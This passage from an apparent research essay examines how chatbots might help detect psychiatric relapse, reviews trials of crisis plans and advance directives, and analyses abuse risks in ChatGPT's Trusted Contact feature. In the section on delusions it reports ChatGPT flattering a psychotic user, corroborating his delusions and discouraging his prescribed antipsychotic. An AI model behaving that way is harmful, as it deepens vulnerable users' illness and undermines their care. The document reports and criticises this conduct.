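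This is a single case, and the injection may explain most of the recovery. Still, the case shows how evidence of a relapse can be split between a chatbot and a family. The remarks about medication, which were the most alarming evidence, were in the chat, while the parents saw the changes in behaviour. An alert could have brought the two together weeks earlier, although it would have come from a company whose product was making matters worse.

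A chatbot service could watch for at least four kinds of change, each with innocent explanations.

| Change | What it might suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More hours of use | Withdrawal from other people | A deadline, a new hobby, a broken leg |
| More use at night | Lost sleep | Shift work, a new baby, travel |
| Faster, longer messages that jump between subjects | Mania | Dictation, or excitement about a project |
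| Talk of missions, coded messages or poisoned medicine | Psychosis | A novel, a religious question, a psychiatry essay |

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, suggest that researchers measure daily hours of chatbot use, night-time use and emotional intensity to test whether they predict psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. They do not present these measures as proven predictors.

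OpenAI already uses classifiers to detect possible signs of psychosis and mania in chats, but recognising a delusion in a message is a different task from predicting a relapse two weeks ahead.

Research on other digital records suggests how hard relapse may be to predict. Gleeson and colleagues describe a system that used Facebook posts to predict relapse in young people with psychosis. Its specificity was 71%, far too low for a service with millions of users. In another study, a model predicted next-day relapse from phone sensors and patients' own reports. It scored 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high score requires both catching most relapses and raising few false alarms. A third team did better by looking for unusual combinations of changes in sensor data and self-reports. Their method had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%, but other researchers need to repeat that result.

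In the year before their first admission to hospital, 36 people with psychotic disorders searched Google less between midnight and 6am. A separate study of 44 people found shorter and less frequent searches around a relapse. Both samples were small, and searching is not the same as confiding in a chatbot. Still, a service that looks only for a surge in use could miss people whose use drops.

A man who suspects that his phone is spying on him may stop typing, and his account will look like that of someone on holiday. Others may move to a different chatbot, or share an account with a brother, which makes their own hours of use hard to pick out. A relative who lives with the user would notice that he has stopped washing, left his dinner outside the door or covered the bedroom window with foil, but a chatbot cannot tell any of this from text.

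Gleeson and colleagues warn that watching for signs of relapse can make people more afraid of it, and that continuous data collection could lead services to assume that surveillance is necessary. A company could therefore let users who have been ill before enter a few signs from their own relapse signature, choose who learns about each one, and switch the monitoring off while they are well. It should not begin by scoring every user's activity at night.

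The response could then follow the same stages as a relapse plan. If a user who had listed late nights as an early sign was typing at 4am for the third night in a row, the chatbot would ask her about it and tell nobody else. If she then began to write about a mission, it could offer to help her call her nurse. It would message her sister only at the stage the user had chosen, and would name the sign they had agreed on so that her sister would understand the message.

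## Crisis plans and directives written in advance

For decades, psychiatric patients have written documents about what other people may do when the patient falls ill, and whether the patient can stop them once the illness has begun. A relapse signature does not cover these questions, because it only records how one person falls ill. Researchers have tested whether the documents reduce compulsory admission, in which doctors use legal powers to keep someone in hospital without consent.

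### Who writes the document and who can revoke it

An advance statement is a record a person makes, while well, of how they want others to treat them in a future crisis. The term covers several more specific documents. A patient negotiates a joint crisis plan with clinicians, usually with a facilitator present. A psychiatric advance directive is more formal, and some places give it legal force. A self-binding directive is one the person wants clinicians to follow even if he or she objects during the crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to untie him while the sirens sang.

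| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance statement | The patient, alone or with help | Often nobody, though staff should consider it | The patient |
| Joint crisis plan | The patient and clinicians together | Clinicians have agreed to it but can usually depart from it | The patient, who can also ask to revise it |
| Psychiatric advance directive | The patient, sometimes with a trained helper | Depends on local law, often with exceptions for emergencies | The patient while they have capacity, and in some places without it |
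| Self-binding directive | The patient, usually with a clinician | Clinicians, if the law recognises it and its conditions are met | The patient, but only while they have capacity |

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is closest to a simple advance statement, because the user can remove the contact at any time. Trusted Contact records much less than most of these documents. Southern Health's *Mental Health Advance Preferences Statement* (2021), a New Zealand form, asks whom the person does and doesn't want included in their care. OpenAI advises a contact who can't reach the user to try another trusted person, so it would help the contact to know whom the user wants left out.

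### Three trials of compulsory admission

*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of joint crisis plans in southern England. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger English trial, known as CRIMSON. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial of directives that patients could write with a peer worker, someone who has had mental illness and has trained to support others.

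| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Compulsory admission with a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| CRIMSON | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

The patients in the first trial had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder and had been in hospital within the previous two years. A project worker explained the plan at one meeting. The patient then met with staff to discuss what to do in a crisis, and could bring a friend, relative or advocate. The patient alone decided what went into the plan and how to word it.

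Ten of the 80 people offered a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 21 of the 80 who received leaflets. That is about one fewer for every seven people offered a plan, a large effect for two meetings. But compulsory treatment was a secondary outcome. Henderson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the main outcomes, which were admissions of any kind and days in hospital. Only 36% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and some of those who declined said nobody would take any notice of a plan.

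CRIMSON found almost no difference in compulsory admissions (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39). Patients with plans rated their relationship with clinicians slightly better, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

The French trial again showed a benefit. All participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been admitted compulsorily in the past year. For every eight people offered a directive, about one fewer had a compulsory admission.

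The document alone is unlikely to explain that result. Of the 196 people offered a directive, 107 completed one, 29 used it in a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 cases. At the control group's rate, about 25 more people in the group would have had a compulsory admission. Even if every directive that staff followed had prevented one, this would not quite account for the difference. Talking through a past crisis with a peer worker may have helped people who never used the document.

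The directives may also have changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. In the directive group, 36% had a psychiatric admission, compared with 40% of the control group. All 79 control patients who were admitted had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the directive group went in only voluntarily. Avoiding compulsory admission would still be a benefit, since people often find being detained frightening and humiliating.

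Clinicians in the trial knew which patients were in the directive group, which could have influenced their decisions to detain. The directive group was also younger and slightly less ill at the start, although Tinland and colleagues adjusted for both.

### Why CRIMSON may have failed

Staff who were supposed to use the plans often showed little interest in them. According to The Mental Elf's *Joint Crisis Plans to prevent compulsory admissions*, the full clinical team was missing from the discussion in a third of cases. In focus groups, many patients complained that staff had not followed the plan in a later crisis, and clinicians often saw care planning as bureaucracy. The trial's average score for delivering the programme as designed was still 86%, so it evidently did not measure whether staff took the plans seriously.

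In *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare*, a review of the wider research, one patient described a psychiatrist who sat at his computer with his back turned while the facilitator spoke. Another said the psychiatrist had refused to let the facilitator into the meeting.

*Advance decision-making in mental health* argues that clinicians' commitment was the key difference between the two English trials. The facilitator in the first trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams already knew, while those in CRIMSON were strangers to the teams and, by this account, less senior. But *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes CRIMSON's facilitators as senior mental health nurses too, so familiarity may have mattered more than rank. Thornicroft and colleagues add that some teams did the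 planning during routine review meetings, where they did not actively take up patients' preferences.

The result is also statistically uncertain. The researchers expected 30% of the control group to have a compulsory admission and designed the trial to detect a fall to 15%. Only 20% of the control group had one, which made a benefit harder to detect. The result is compatible with plans reducing compulsory admission from 20% to about 13%, or raising it to about 26%.

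Poor delivery is a plausible explanation, but supporters of almost any failed treatment can offer it afterwards. The smaller trial's positive result may have been partly luck. If plans work only when staff are enthusiastic, that is a serious limitation, because most health services can't count on enthusiasm.

In CRIMSON, Barrett and colleagues also estimated at least a 90% probability that the plans were better value than usual care for Black patients, but they found no similar evidence for White or Asian patients. The estimate for Black patients is uncertain because the trial recruited about 125 Black participants instead of the planned 182, but the finding deserves another trial.

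### What later research adds

In 2019, Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five randomised trials. According to Tinland and colleagues, this meta-analysis found a 25% lower risk of compulsory admission with advance statements than with usual care, but reached no firm conclusions about symptoms or patients' relationships with clinicians. If 20% of patients would otherwise be compulsorily admitted, a 25% reduction would lower that to 15%.

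*Zero Tolerance for Coercion* describes a less encouraging meta-analysis of six trials of shared decision-making, a broader category that includes crisis plans. It found only a weak association between shared decision-making and fewer compulsory admissions. It is also unclear who should help patients write a plan. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared plans made with a patient advocate, plans made with a clinician, and no plan. Tinland and colleagues judged that earlier trials had weaker results when advocates or researchers helped than when health professionals did, but their own trial suggests that peer workers can help effectively.

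*A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) describes a feasibility trial of planning combined with monitoring. This combination is closer to what an AI assistant might do, but like the EMPOWER trial, the study is not designed to show whether the treatment works.

A plan is also useless if nobody can find it. In the French trial, staff learned of a directive from the patient, or from a companion or caregiver who knew about it, so a patient might have had to mention it during a psychotic episode. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Digital Advance Choice Documents* (2023) describes a prototype for use in clinics. An electronic plan is easier to find and update, but a psychiatrist can ignore it as easily as a paper one.

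Crisis plans probably reduce compulsory admission somewhat when clinicians help make them and then follow them. The trials did not test self-binding or messages from a technology company.

### Should a past decision outweigh a present refusal?

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder has lost his savings in two manic episodes. While he is well, he writes that he wants his doctors to admit him if he again starts sleeping three hours a night and buying cars, whatever he says at the time. In the next episode, he tells them he has changed his mind.

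The case for admitting him is that he knows from experience what mania does to his judgement. His plan reflects values he has held for years, while his refusal may come from a state that will pass in weeks and that he will regret. If he has lost capacity, someone else will have to decide for him anyway, and following his own instructions seems more respectful than relying on a doctor's view of his interests.

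On the other side, the man refusing now is the one who will be locked in a ward or have to take the drug. He may have learned something since he wrote the plan, such as how badly a particular hospital treats people. Clinicians may have pressed him to sign it, or may interpret its conditions too broadly. Some critics also think that treating people over their objection always violates their human rights, whatever they signed beforehand.

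Much of the disagreement depends on whether the man still has the capacity to decide. If he does, his refusal is an ordinary change of mind and should normally prevail. If he doesn't, the case for following the earlier plan is much stronger. But people usually lose capacity gradually, and the best time to act may be shortly before it has clearly gone. A directive that takes effect that early prevents more damage but also overrides someone who may still be able to decide.

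In a survey that Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK gave written answers about self-binding directives. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed the idea, mostly because they recognised a clear shift to distorted thinking when they were unwell. Another 65 (12%) rejected it. Some doubted it would work in practice, some thought their thinking when unwell was still valid, and others raised human rights concerns.

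This is strong evidence that doctors and families are not the only people who want such directives. But the respondents had chosen to complete a survey and were answering in principle. People who have had a directive enforced against them might answer differently.

The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has governed them since January 2020. The person makes the directive with a clinician while they have capacity, and describes when they would want compulsory care and what kind. If that situation arises, a court must still authorise the care, so the person's earlier consent does not leave the decision to whoever holds the directive.

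### Delusions that grow alongside chatbot use

AI-associated delusions are delusions that form or grow alongside sustained chatbot use. The term comes from a 2026 paper in The Lancet Psychiatry by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. According to Sim, in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots*, Morrin prefers it to "AI psychosis" because the 20 media reports he analysed contained no evidence that chatbots cause hallucinations or disordered thinking. He sorted the delusions into grandiose, romantic and paranoid types, and the grandiose type was the most common.

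*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which someone comes to trust a chatbot through everyday tasks and then starts to discuss personal or philosophical questions with it. The chatbot tends to agree and sometimes invents supporting detail, so the person becomes more certain and spends longer talking to it, often while sleeping less. An emerging illness may also cause the heavy use.

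The clearest published example is the case described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He recovered over several weeks. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the psychosis, and say nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed, if at all.

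*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a US health system and estimated that 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700, had a documented case of AI psychosis. The true figure is probably higher, because many clinicians don't ask about chatbots. Cases were most common among people in their first episode of psychosis. This limits what advance planning can achieve, because someone who has never been ill has no relapse signature and little reason to write a plan.

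Planning could do more to prevent a second episode. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who recovered from such delusions but became psychotic again three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots intensively. She and her doctors could have listed all three in a plan while she was well.

### A plan that the assistant would hold

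*Delusions by design*, a 2025 preprint by Morrin, Thomas Pollak and colleagues, proposes a similar approach that combines personal instructions for an AI assistant, regular check-ins, digital advance statements and safeguards for escalating a concern.

*How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes a digital safety plan that a patient would write with their clinical team. The plan would anticipate how the patient might use a chatbot early in a relapse and specify how the chatbot should respond. It could list themes from past delusions and the patient's own warning signs, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if any of these reappeared. The patient could also write a message to their future self for the chatbot to show them when they seemed to be losing touch with reality.

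The last idea is especially attractive. A man who distrusts his doctors and his wife may still listen to his own words.

The preprint calls for urgent trials of these protocols, designed with patients and clinicians. Sim reports that the 2026 Lancet Psychiatry version also calls for patients and clinicians to help design them. Both versions are proposals, and no trial of the full package appears to have reported results. Researchers have tested some related interventions, but without an AI assistant.

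| Proposed element | Closest tested intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital advance statement | Crisis plans and directives made with a helper | Probably fewer compulsory admissions, with one large null trial |
| Personal warning signs | Training to recognise early signs | Fewer recurrences in bipolar disorder, weaker evidence in schizophrenia |
| Escalation to another person | ITAREPS emails to psychiatrists | Psychiatrists followed the instructions 39% of the time |
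| Message to one's future self | Apparently none | Unknown |

A user who becomes ill can delete or reverse instructions typed into a chatbot. People can also write instructions that keep help away, as Sophie Rottenberg did when she told ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, which is when someone becoming manic would need them. The plan should therefore be kept outside the conversation, in software that checks for the agreed signs however long the chat has become.

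### Ruth's plan

Ruth, a hypothetical 41-year-old bookkeeper with bipolar disorder, has had two manic episodes. In March, while well, she writes a crisis plan with her community nurse for an AI assistant that can store one.

| Part of the plan | What Ruth chooses |
|---|---|
| Personal signs | Typing between 1am and 5am on three nights in a week, and saying she has stopped taking lithium |
| First response | Show her the note she wrote to herself, ask about sleep, and offer to help her call the nurse. Tell nobody else |
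| Named contact | Her friend Dina, who has agreed and has the nurse's number and the local crisis line |
| When to write to Dina | When both signs are present and 24 hours have passed since the assistant told Ruth so |
| How to stop an alert | Ruth speaks to Dina or the nurse, who confirms it |
| What Dina learns | Which signs have appeared and a request to ring that day, but nothing else from the chats |
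| Cancelling the plan | Takes effect after 72 hours |

The cancellation rule is a mild form of self-binding. It keeps Ruth's earlier decision in force for three days after she rejects it, but it doesn't compel her to accept treatment.

In June, Ruth has a true relapse. She types past 3am on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant shows her the note about how she always thinks she is fine at this stage, and she replies that she is busy with a plan to open a hotel. At 8pm on Thursday, she writes that she has stopped her lithium because it dulls her. The assistant tells her that both signs are now present and offers to help her ring the nurse. It also tells her that it will write to Dina in 24 hours unless she speaks to Dina or the nurse first.

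At 2am on Friday, Ruth cancels the plan. It stays in force until 2am on Monday, so Dina still gets the message at 8pm on Friday. She rings, hears how fast Ruth is talking and goes round with a takeaway. Ruth is furious but lets her stay, and the next morning they call the crisis line together. Ruth may still need to go into hospital, but she hasn't yet signed a lease on the hotel.

Ruth cancelled the arrangement 18 hours before the message to Dina was due, because of the illness the arrangement was meant to detect. If the cancellation had taken effect at once, Dina would have heard nothing.

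**A false alarm.** Ruth shows both signs in November. Her father has a stroke in Vancouver, and she is awake at 3am for three nights, speaking to the hospital and using the assistant to look up medical terms. Her psychiatrist has also just taken her off lithium because of a blood test, and she asks the assistant what to expect.

Ruth explains, truthfully, why she is awake and why she has stopped taking her lithium. The assistant can't verify either explanation, and she had a confident one in June too, so it starts the 24-hour wait. Exhausted and insulted, Ruth cancels the plan and goes back to her calls. The next evening Dina learns for the first time that Ruth has stopped her lithium, and spends a frightened hour trying to reach her.

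This does less harm than missing a relapse, but Ruth had capacity the whole time, so the service ignored a valid decision and disclosed part of her medical history against her wishes. A two-minute call to Dina would have prevented it, but Ruth would have had to know that and find the energy to make the call during one of the worst weeks of her life.

Ruth could later improve the plan, for example by letting her nurse record an agreed change of medication, so that the assistant no longer has to rely on Ruth's word. But no revision will remove the basic problem that her chats in June and November contained the same late nights, stopped drug and angry cancellation.

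### Immediate removal, delay and capacity

ChatGPT lets users remove a trusted contact immediately, which protects people whose friendships have ended, who have changed their minds, or who now fear the person they named. The company also never has to decide whether a user is well enough to withdraw consent. But a user who becomes ill can remove the contact just before the contact would have helped, as Ruth would have done in June.

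To accept cancellations only from users with capacity, the company would have to judge who has it, which it is badly placed to do. The same person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another during a single illness. Clinicians found that Shah and Morrin's patient lacked capacity to consent to admission and to decide about using chatbots. During a later admission he still had poor insight at first, but clinicians judged that he had capacity to refuse his antipsychotic, and they stopped it. The clinicians had examined him in person and could talk to his partner and relatives.

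A company would mostly have text to judge from. Morrin argues that nobody can reliably tell a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states can write similar things, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A reviewer working to a one-hour deadline can't ask Ruth to explain the decision in her own words, or see that she hasn't sat down since breakfast.

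The chatbot may be no better at judging capacity. When Shah and Morrin's patient asked what mania was, ChatGPT said it usually came with a loss of insight and added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care." It treated his question as evidence of insight, which his doctors found he lacked. The model was GPT-4o, and newer models may answer more carefully, but a better answer would still not be an assessment of capacity.

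A company also has its own interests. It may keep alerts running over a user's objection because it fears a lawsuit, or stop them because it fears losing customers. In the Netherlands, a court reviews a patient's directive before it is enforced. A message to a friend is much less serious than detention and doesn't need a judge, but it can lead to detention, so the user should at least be able to complain to someone outside the company.

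A fixed delay requires no judgement about capacity. Ruth's 72 hours apply whether she is manic or just annoyed, and she chose them herself. But the delay also overrides people who have capacity, and its benefit is limited. A manic episode can last for weeks, so someone who cancels early in one can still be manic when the delay ends, and others will switch to a different chatbot.

Removing a contact should still take effect immediately by default. A company could offer a delay as a separate choice for people who have been ill before, preferably when they write the plan with a clinician. The delay could lapse after a year unless the user renews it. Because a controlling partner could insist on the delay, the company should not offer it until users have a safe way to get out of it if their contact becomes dangerous.

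A trial could randomly assign people who want such a plan to immediate or delayed cancellation. The researchers should count relapses and compulsory admissions, and also record how often contacts act on a message, since CRIMSON's plans seem to have failed because people didn't use them. Some weeks after each disputed alert, they should also ask participants whether they would choose the same delay again, because the answer might change, as it would if Ruth said yes after June and no after November.

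## Coercive control and unsafe contacts

Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats by which one person dominates another. A suicidal user may well name a partner as their trusted contact, and a partner is also the person best placed to control them. Delaying a user's request to cancel alerts could keep them active through a manic episode, but it could also keep an abuser informed about someone who is trying to get away.

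### How often suicidal people have an abusive partner

The best population data come from England. *Intimate partner violence, suicidality, and self-harm* (McManus, Walby and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 7,058 adults, who typed answers about abuse by a current or former partner into the interviewer's laptop.

| Group | Abused by a partner in the past year | Ever abused by a partner |
|---|---|---|
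| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Suicide attempt in the past year | 23.1% | 49.7% |

The 23.1% is imprecise because only 44 people had attempted suicide in the past year, nine of whom reported abuse in that time. The middle row covers 352 people and is a better guide to the users that alerts are meant for. Among people with suicidal thoughts, 19.1% of women and 10.3% of men had suffered abuse in the past year.

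Poverty, bereavement and other hardships explain only part of the link between abuse and suicide attempts. After adjusting for them, McManus and colleagues found that people abused in the past year had 3.79 times the odds of a suicide attempt (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 7.53). A survey taken at one time can't show that the abuse came first, and suicidal people may also be more vulnerable to abuse.

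The survey probably missed some of the worst cases, because it left out people in refuges and some participants may have had a violent partner in the next room. Its questions also didn't cover monitoring or isolation, so it measures abuse in general and not coercive control. If the 14.8% applied to the roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week who may show signs of suicidal planning, about 220,000 of them would have been abused by a partner in the past year. English adults in 2014 are an imperfect guide to ChatGPT's users, but even a much lower figure would be too many people to treat as exceptions.

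Police records show that a suicidal person's partner is sometimes part of the danger. *Domestic Homicides and Suspected Victim Suicides 2020-2025* (2026), from NCVPP, a national policing centre for England and Wales, counts 150 suspected suicides of domestic abuse victims in the year to March 2025, against 80 killings by a partner or former partner. Over five years, a history of coercive and controlling behaviour appeared in 56% of the suspected suicides and 42% of the partner killings. The records don't prove that abuse caused each suicide, and NCVPP thinks better recording explains the rise in reported cases.

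### Control through shared accounts and tracking

Abusers often use ordinary products bought for other reasons. Lisa Sugiura, a professor of cybercrime and gender, and her colleague Jason Nurse describe abusers using Bluetooth trackers, smart speakers and wearable devices to control or stalk their victims. Apple added warnings about unknown trackers in later updates, although many people thought its AirTags should have had them from the start. Safety products carry the same risk. *Understanding Mobile App Reviews to Guide Misuse Audits* (2023), which uses app reviews to look for misuse, lists family-safety and parental-control apps alongside phone trackers.

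Shared accounts can give an abuser access that the other person doesn't know about. *Shortchanged* (2024) used consumer complaints to study financial abuse by partners. It found that unclear rules about who owns an account and who may use it left victims exposed. Most digital accounts also didn't clearly show when someone had withdrawn another person's access, so an attack could go unnoticed until much later.

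Abuse often continues after a relationship ends. *Receiving threatening or obscene messages from a partner and mental health* (McManus, Bebbington and colleagues, 2021) used the same English survey and found that 6.6% of adults who had ever had a partner had received repeated threatening or obscene messages from a current or former one. Just over half of these people were single, separated, divorced or widowed when interviewed. Those who had received such messages in the past year had about twice the odds of suicidal thoughts, after adjustment for other abuse.

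Chatbots also keep a written record of private conversations. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI's Next Safety Test*, points out that if someone asks ChatGPT how to leave safely, the question may be saved in a sidebar that anyone sharing the device can read. Many domestic violence websites have a quick-exit button that switches to a neutral page, but D'Rosario found none in ChatGPT. He argues that OpenAI worked hard on users' internal distress but neglected danger from other people in the home. He wrote before Trusted Contact existed, but the feature makes his criticism more pressing because it sends information to someone who may live in that home.

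### Four ways to misuse a trusted contact

No published report appears to describe misuse of Trusted Contact itself. The table separates misuse documented in similar technologies from misuse that is only inferred.

| Situation | Status of the evidence | Main protection in ChatGPT's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A partner pressures the user to nominate them | Documented for shared passwords and locations, inferred for alerts | The user can remove the contact |
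| A partner with access to the account nominates themselves | Documented for shared financial accounts, inferred for alerts | The user gets a warning before any human review |
| A user names a former partner and threatens suicide to force contact | Advocates describe such threats, but their use through alerts is inferred | The former partner must accept |
| A contact uses an alert as proof of instability | Inferred | The notice contains no transcript and admits it may be wrong |

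A man who already insists on seeing his girlfriend's location could pressure her to prove her trust by adding him as her contact. OpenAI requires the contact to be an adult and to accept the role, which he would willingly do. She would also have to tick a consent box, but she could do that with him standing beside her. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can be honest with, but its published steps include no check on whether the user chose freely. Because each account has only one contact, he would also take the place of a safer friend.

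If she later told ChatGPT that she was suicidal, perhaps because of him, he would learn from the notice that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. He might then demand her phone and read the chats that OpenAI had withheld. ChatGPT would warn her first, but the help pages don't specify whether removing him at that point would stop the notice.

A partner who finds the user's laptop unlocked could nominate himself as her trusted contact. He could enter his own email address, tick the consent box and accept the invitation on his phone. OpenAI's instructions for adding a contact don't mention a password check. They say the user will be notified if the person doesn't accept, but don't mention notifying her if the person does. She could discover the change in Settings, or when ChatGPT warns her that it might notify her contact.

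As long as an abuser can open his partner's account, he learns little from an alert that he couldn't read for himself. The danger is greater after he moves out or she changes her password. He can no longer see her chats, but unless she thinks to check the setting, he remains her trusted contact and will be alerted if she becomes suicidal.

**Threats by the user.** In this case, the user is the abuser and the contact is at risk of being controlled. *Suicide Threats as a Weapon of Coercive Control* (Knight, 2024) describes abusers who threaten suicide to manipulate a partner, and the difficulty police have in protecting both people. It is an advocacy page and doesn't establish how common the tactic is. With Trusted Contact, a man could write about suicide so that his former girlfriend gets an official-looking request to call him.

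Reviewers could not safely assume he was bluffing, because a threat can be both manipulative and sincere. *Perpetration of intimate partner violence and suicide attempt* (Carlisle, Whyte and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used violence against a partner had higher odds of a suicide attempt in the past year (3.6 times for men and 4.2 times for women, after adjustment for background). Much of the link disappeared when the researchers also accounted for other hardships, alcohol, drugs and abuse these people had suffered themselves. The paper also cites research in which men on court-ordered programmes for violent partners had a suicide rate nearly 30 times as high.

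The requirement to accept an invitation protects a former partner. OpenAI also blocks repeat invitations if she declines, but its help pages describe no such block when an invitation expires unanswered, so a woman who has learned to ignore everything from her ex might receive another. Blocking his number may not stop the invitations, because they come from ChatGPT. If she accepted while they were still together, leaving the role can take up to a week.

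A woman whose abuser names her as his trusted contact should be able to leave the role with one click and block all future invitations. If she receives a notice about him, she should also be able to reply that she can't safely contact him, so that the service can direct him to crisis support instead. Otherwise she has to choose between contacting an abuser and fearing that he will die if she ignores the message. *What happens when your abuser kills himself?* (Livingston, 2026) reports that domestic abuse services rarely support women whose abusive partners die by suicide, and that the women in the article felt both relief and grief. A woman who had ignored a notice before such a death could also feel guilt.

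**An alert as evidence.** A father in a custody dispute could show a court an alert from OpenAI saying that his former wife had discussed suicide. A daughter who wants control of her elderly father's money could present a similar alert as a sign that he can no longer make decisions. The alert would be dated and come from a company with no obvious stake in the case, which might make it seem more reliable than it is. Suicidal thoughts alone don't show that someone lacks decision-making capacity or can't look after a child.

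OpenAI's rules limit what the notice reveals but apparently not what a contact may do with it. The notice is also hard to challenge without a transcript. The mother might have to show the court her private chats to prove that she had been discussing a novel. People in custody disputes may therefore avoid the feature or stop confiding in ChatGPT.

OpenAI could add a sentence to the notice saying that it is not a clinical assessment or evidence of the person's capacity or fitness as a parent. The father could still produce the notice, but the mother's lawyer could cite that sentence in response. The addition would slightly lengthen a message that should stay short.

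### The message sent to a removed contact

When a user removes a contact, ChatGPT sends that person a brief notification. This could expose someone who is preparing to leave. Many people plan a departure in secret for weeks, and NCVPP lists separation among the risk factors that appear alongside coercive control. If a woman removes her husband as her contact three days before she plans to move out, the notification could prompt him to question her while she is still living with him.

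The notification doesn't prove that she chose to remove him. OpenAI tells removed contacts that removal can have several reasons, including that they were too young to be eligible. Changing a contact's phone number also involves removing and re-inviting them, so she could say she was correcting his number. A suspicious husband may not believe her, especially if no new invitation arrives.

OpenAI's help pages don't explain why the company tells contacts they have been removed, but there are good reasons to do so. A sister who thinks she is still the contact may assume that silence means all is well. If she knows she has been removed, she can pay closer attention or ask whether something has happened. Removal can be a warning sign that someone is becoming ill or withdrawing from the people close to them. Contacts also have a fair claim to know when a company no longer needs their details.

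Some alternatives would protect more users than the present rule does.

| Alternative | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silent removal | The contact gets no signal that the user may be leaving | A supportive contact may wrongly rely on future alerts |
| Delayed message | The user has time to reach safety first | The contact is misinformed until the message arrives |
| Routine expiry | Removal looks the same as an arrangement that ended on schedule | Users who forget to renew lose their protection |

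When a user removes a trusted contact, the best default is probably to stop all alerts immediately and let the user choose when the contact is told, within a limit of perhaps 60 days. A user who says the contact is dangerous should be able to choose that the contact is never told. Some supportive contacts would then keep expecting alerts, but they can still phone the user, whereas if a husband learns too early that his wife is leaving, the harm to her may be irreversible.

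Before someone confirms a removal, ChatGPT should also state clearly that the contact will be told about it. The help page mentions a "confirmation flow" but doesn't say whether it includes this warning. Adding the warning would be easy and needn't wait for a larger redesign.

### What Apple's Safety Check does better

Apple announced Safety Check in June 2022 as part of iOS 16, its iPhone software. According to MacRumors' *iOS 16 Introduces Safety Check to Help Users in Abusive Relationships* (2022), the company designed it to help people in abusive relationships stop sharing passwords, locations and other information with a partner.

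Apple's Safety Check works in two ways. An emergency reset quickly removes the access a user has given to other people. It signs the user out of iCloud on other devices, resets privacy permissions and limits messages to the phone they are using. *Shortchanged* describes a slower guided review, which shows what data the user shares with whom, which apps have permission to use it and which devices are logged in to the user's Apple ID. The user can then change these settings, and Safety Check explains the possible consequences.

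That explanation is valuable because cutting off access can provoke an abuser. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Apple Safety Check; How It Works* advises people whose safety plan includes the feature to use it as close as possible to when they leave, so that a partner has less time to notice changes. The hotline also notes that the feature requires iOS 16 or later and a personal Apple ID, and that some functions may not work on a managed phone.

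WESNET, an Australian network of women's services, welcomed Safety Check as a quick way to find out what an abuser could see and to remove that access "if safe to do so". It still recommends using a device the abuser can't get into for messages he must not see. *Shortchanged* treats Safety Check as a model but suggests a financial version would also need to show who has access in a bank branch or over the phone. Someone can secure their iPhone and still leave a partner with access to their other accounts.

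ChatGPT could borrow the guided review. One page could show the current contact, the date someone added them and every device logged in to the account, with options to sign out the other devices and delete sensitive chats. This would help most with self-nomination, because the user could see both the unwanted contact and the device probably used to add them. But if a partner has the password or regularly inspects the phone, he could open the same page and see what she has changed. The page should therefore link to a domestic abuse service and suggest making a plan on another device before changing anything.

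### When the contact is part of the delusion

A user can also endanger a contact who has done nothing wrong. Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut.

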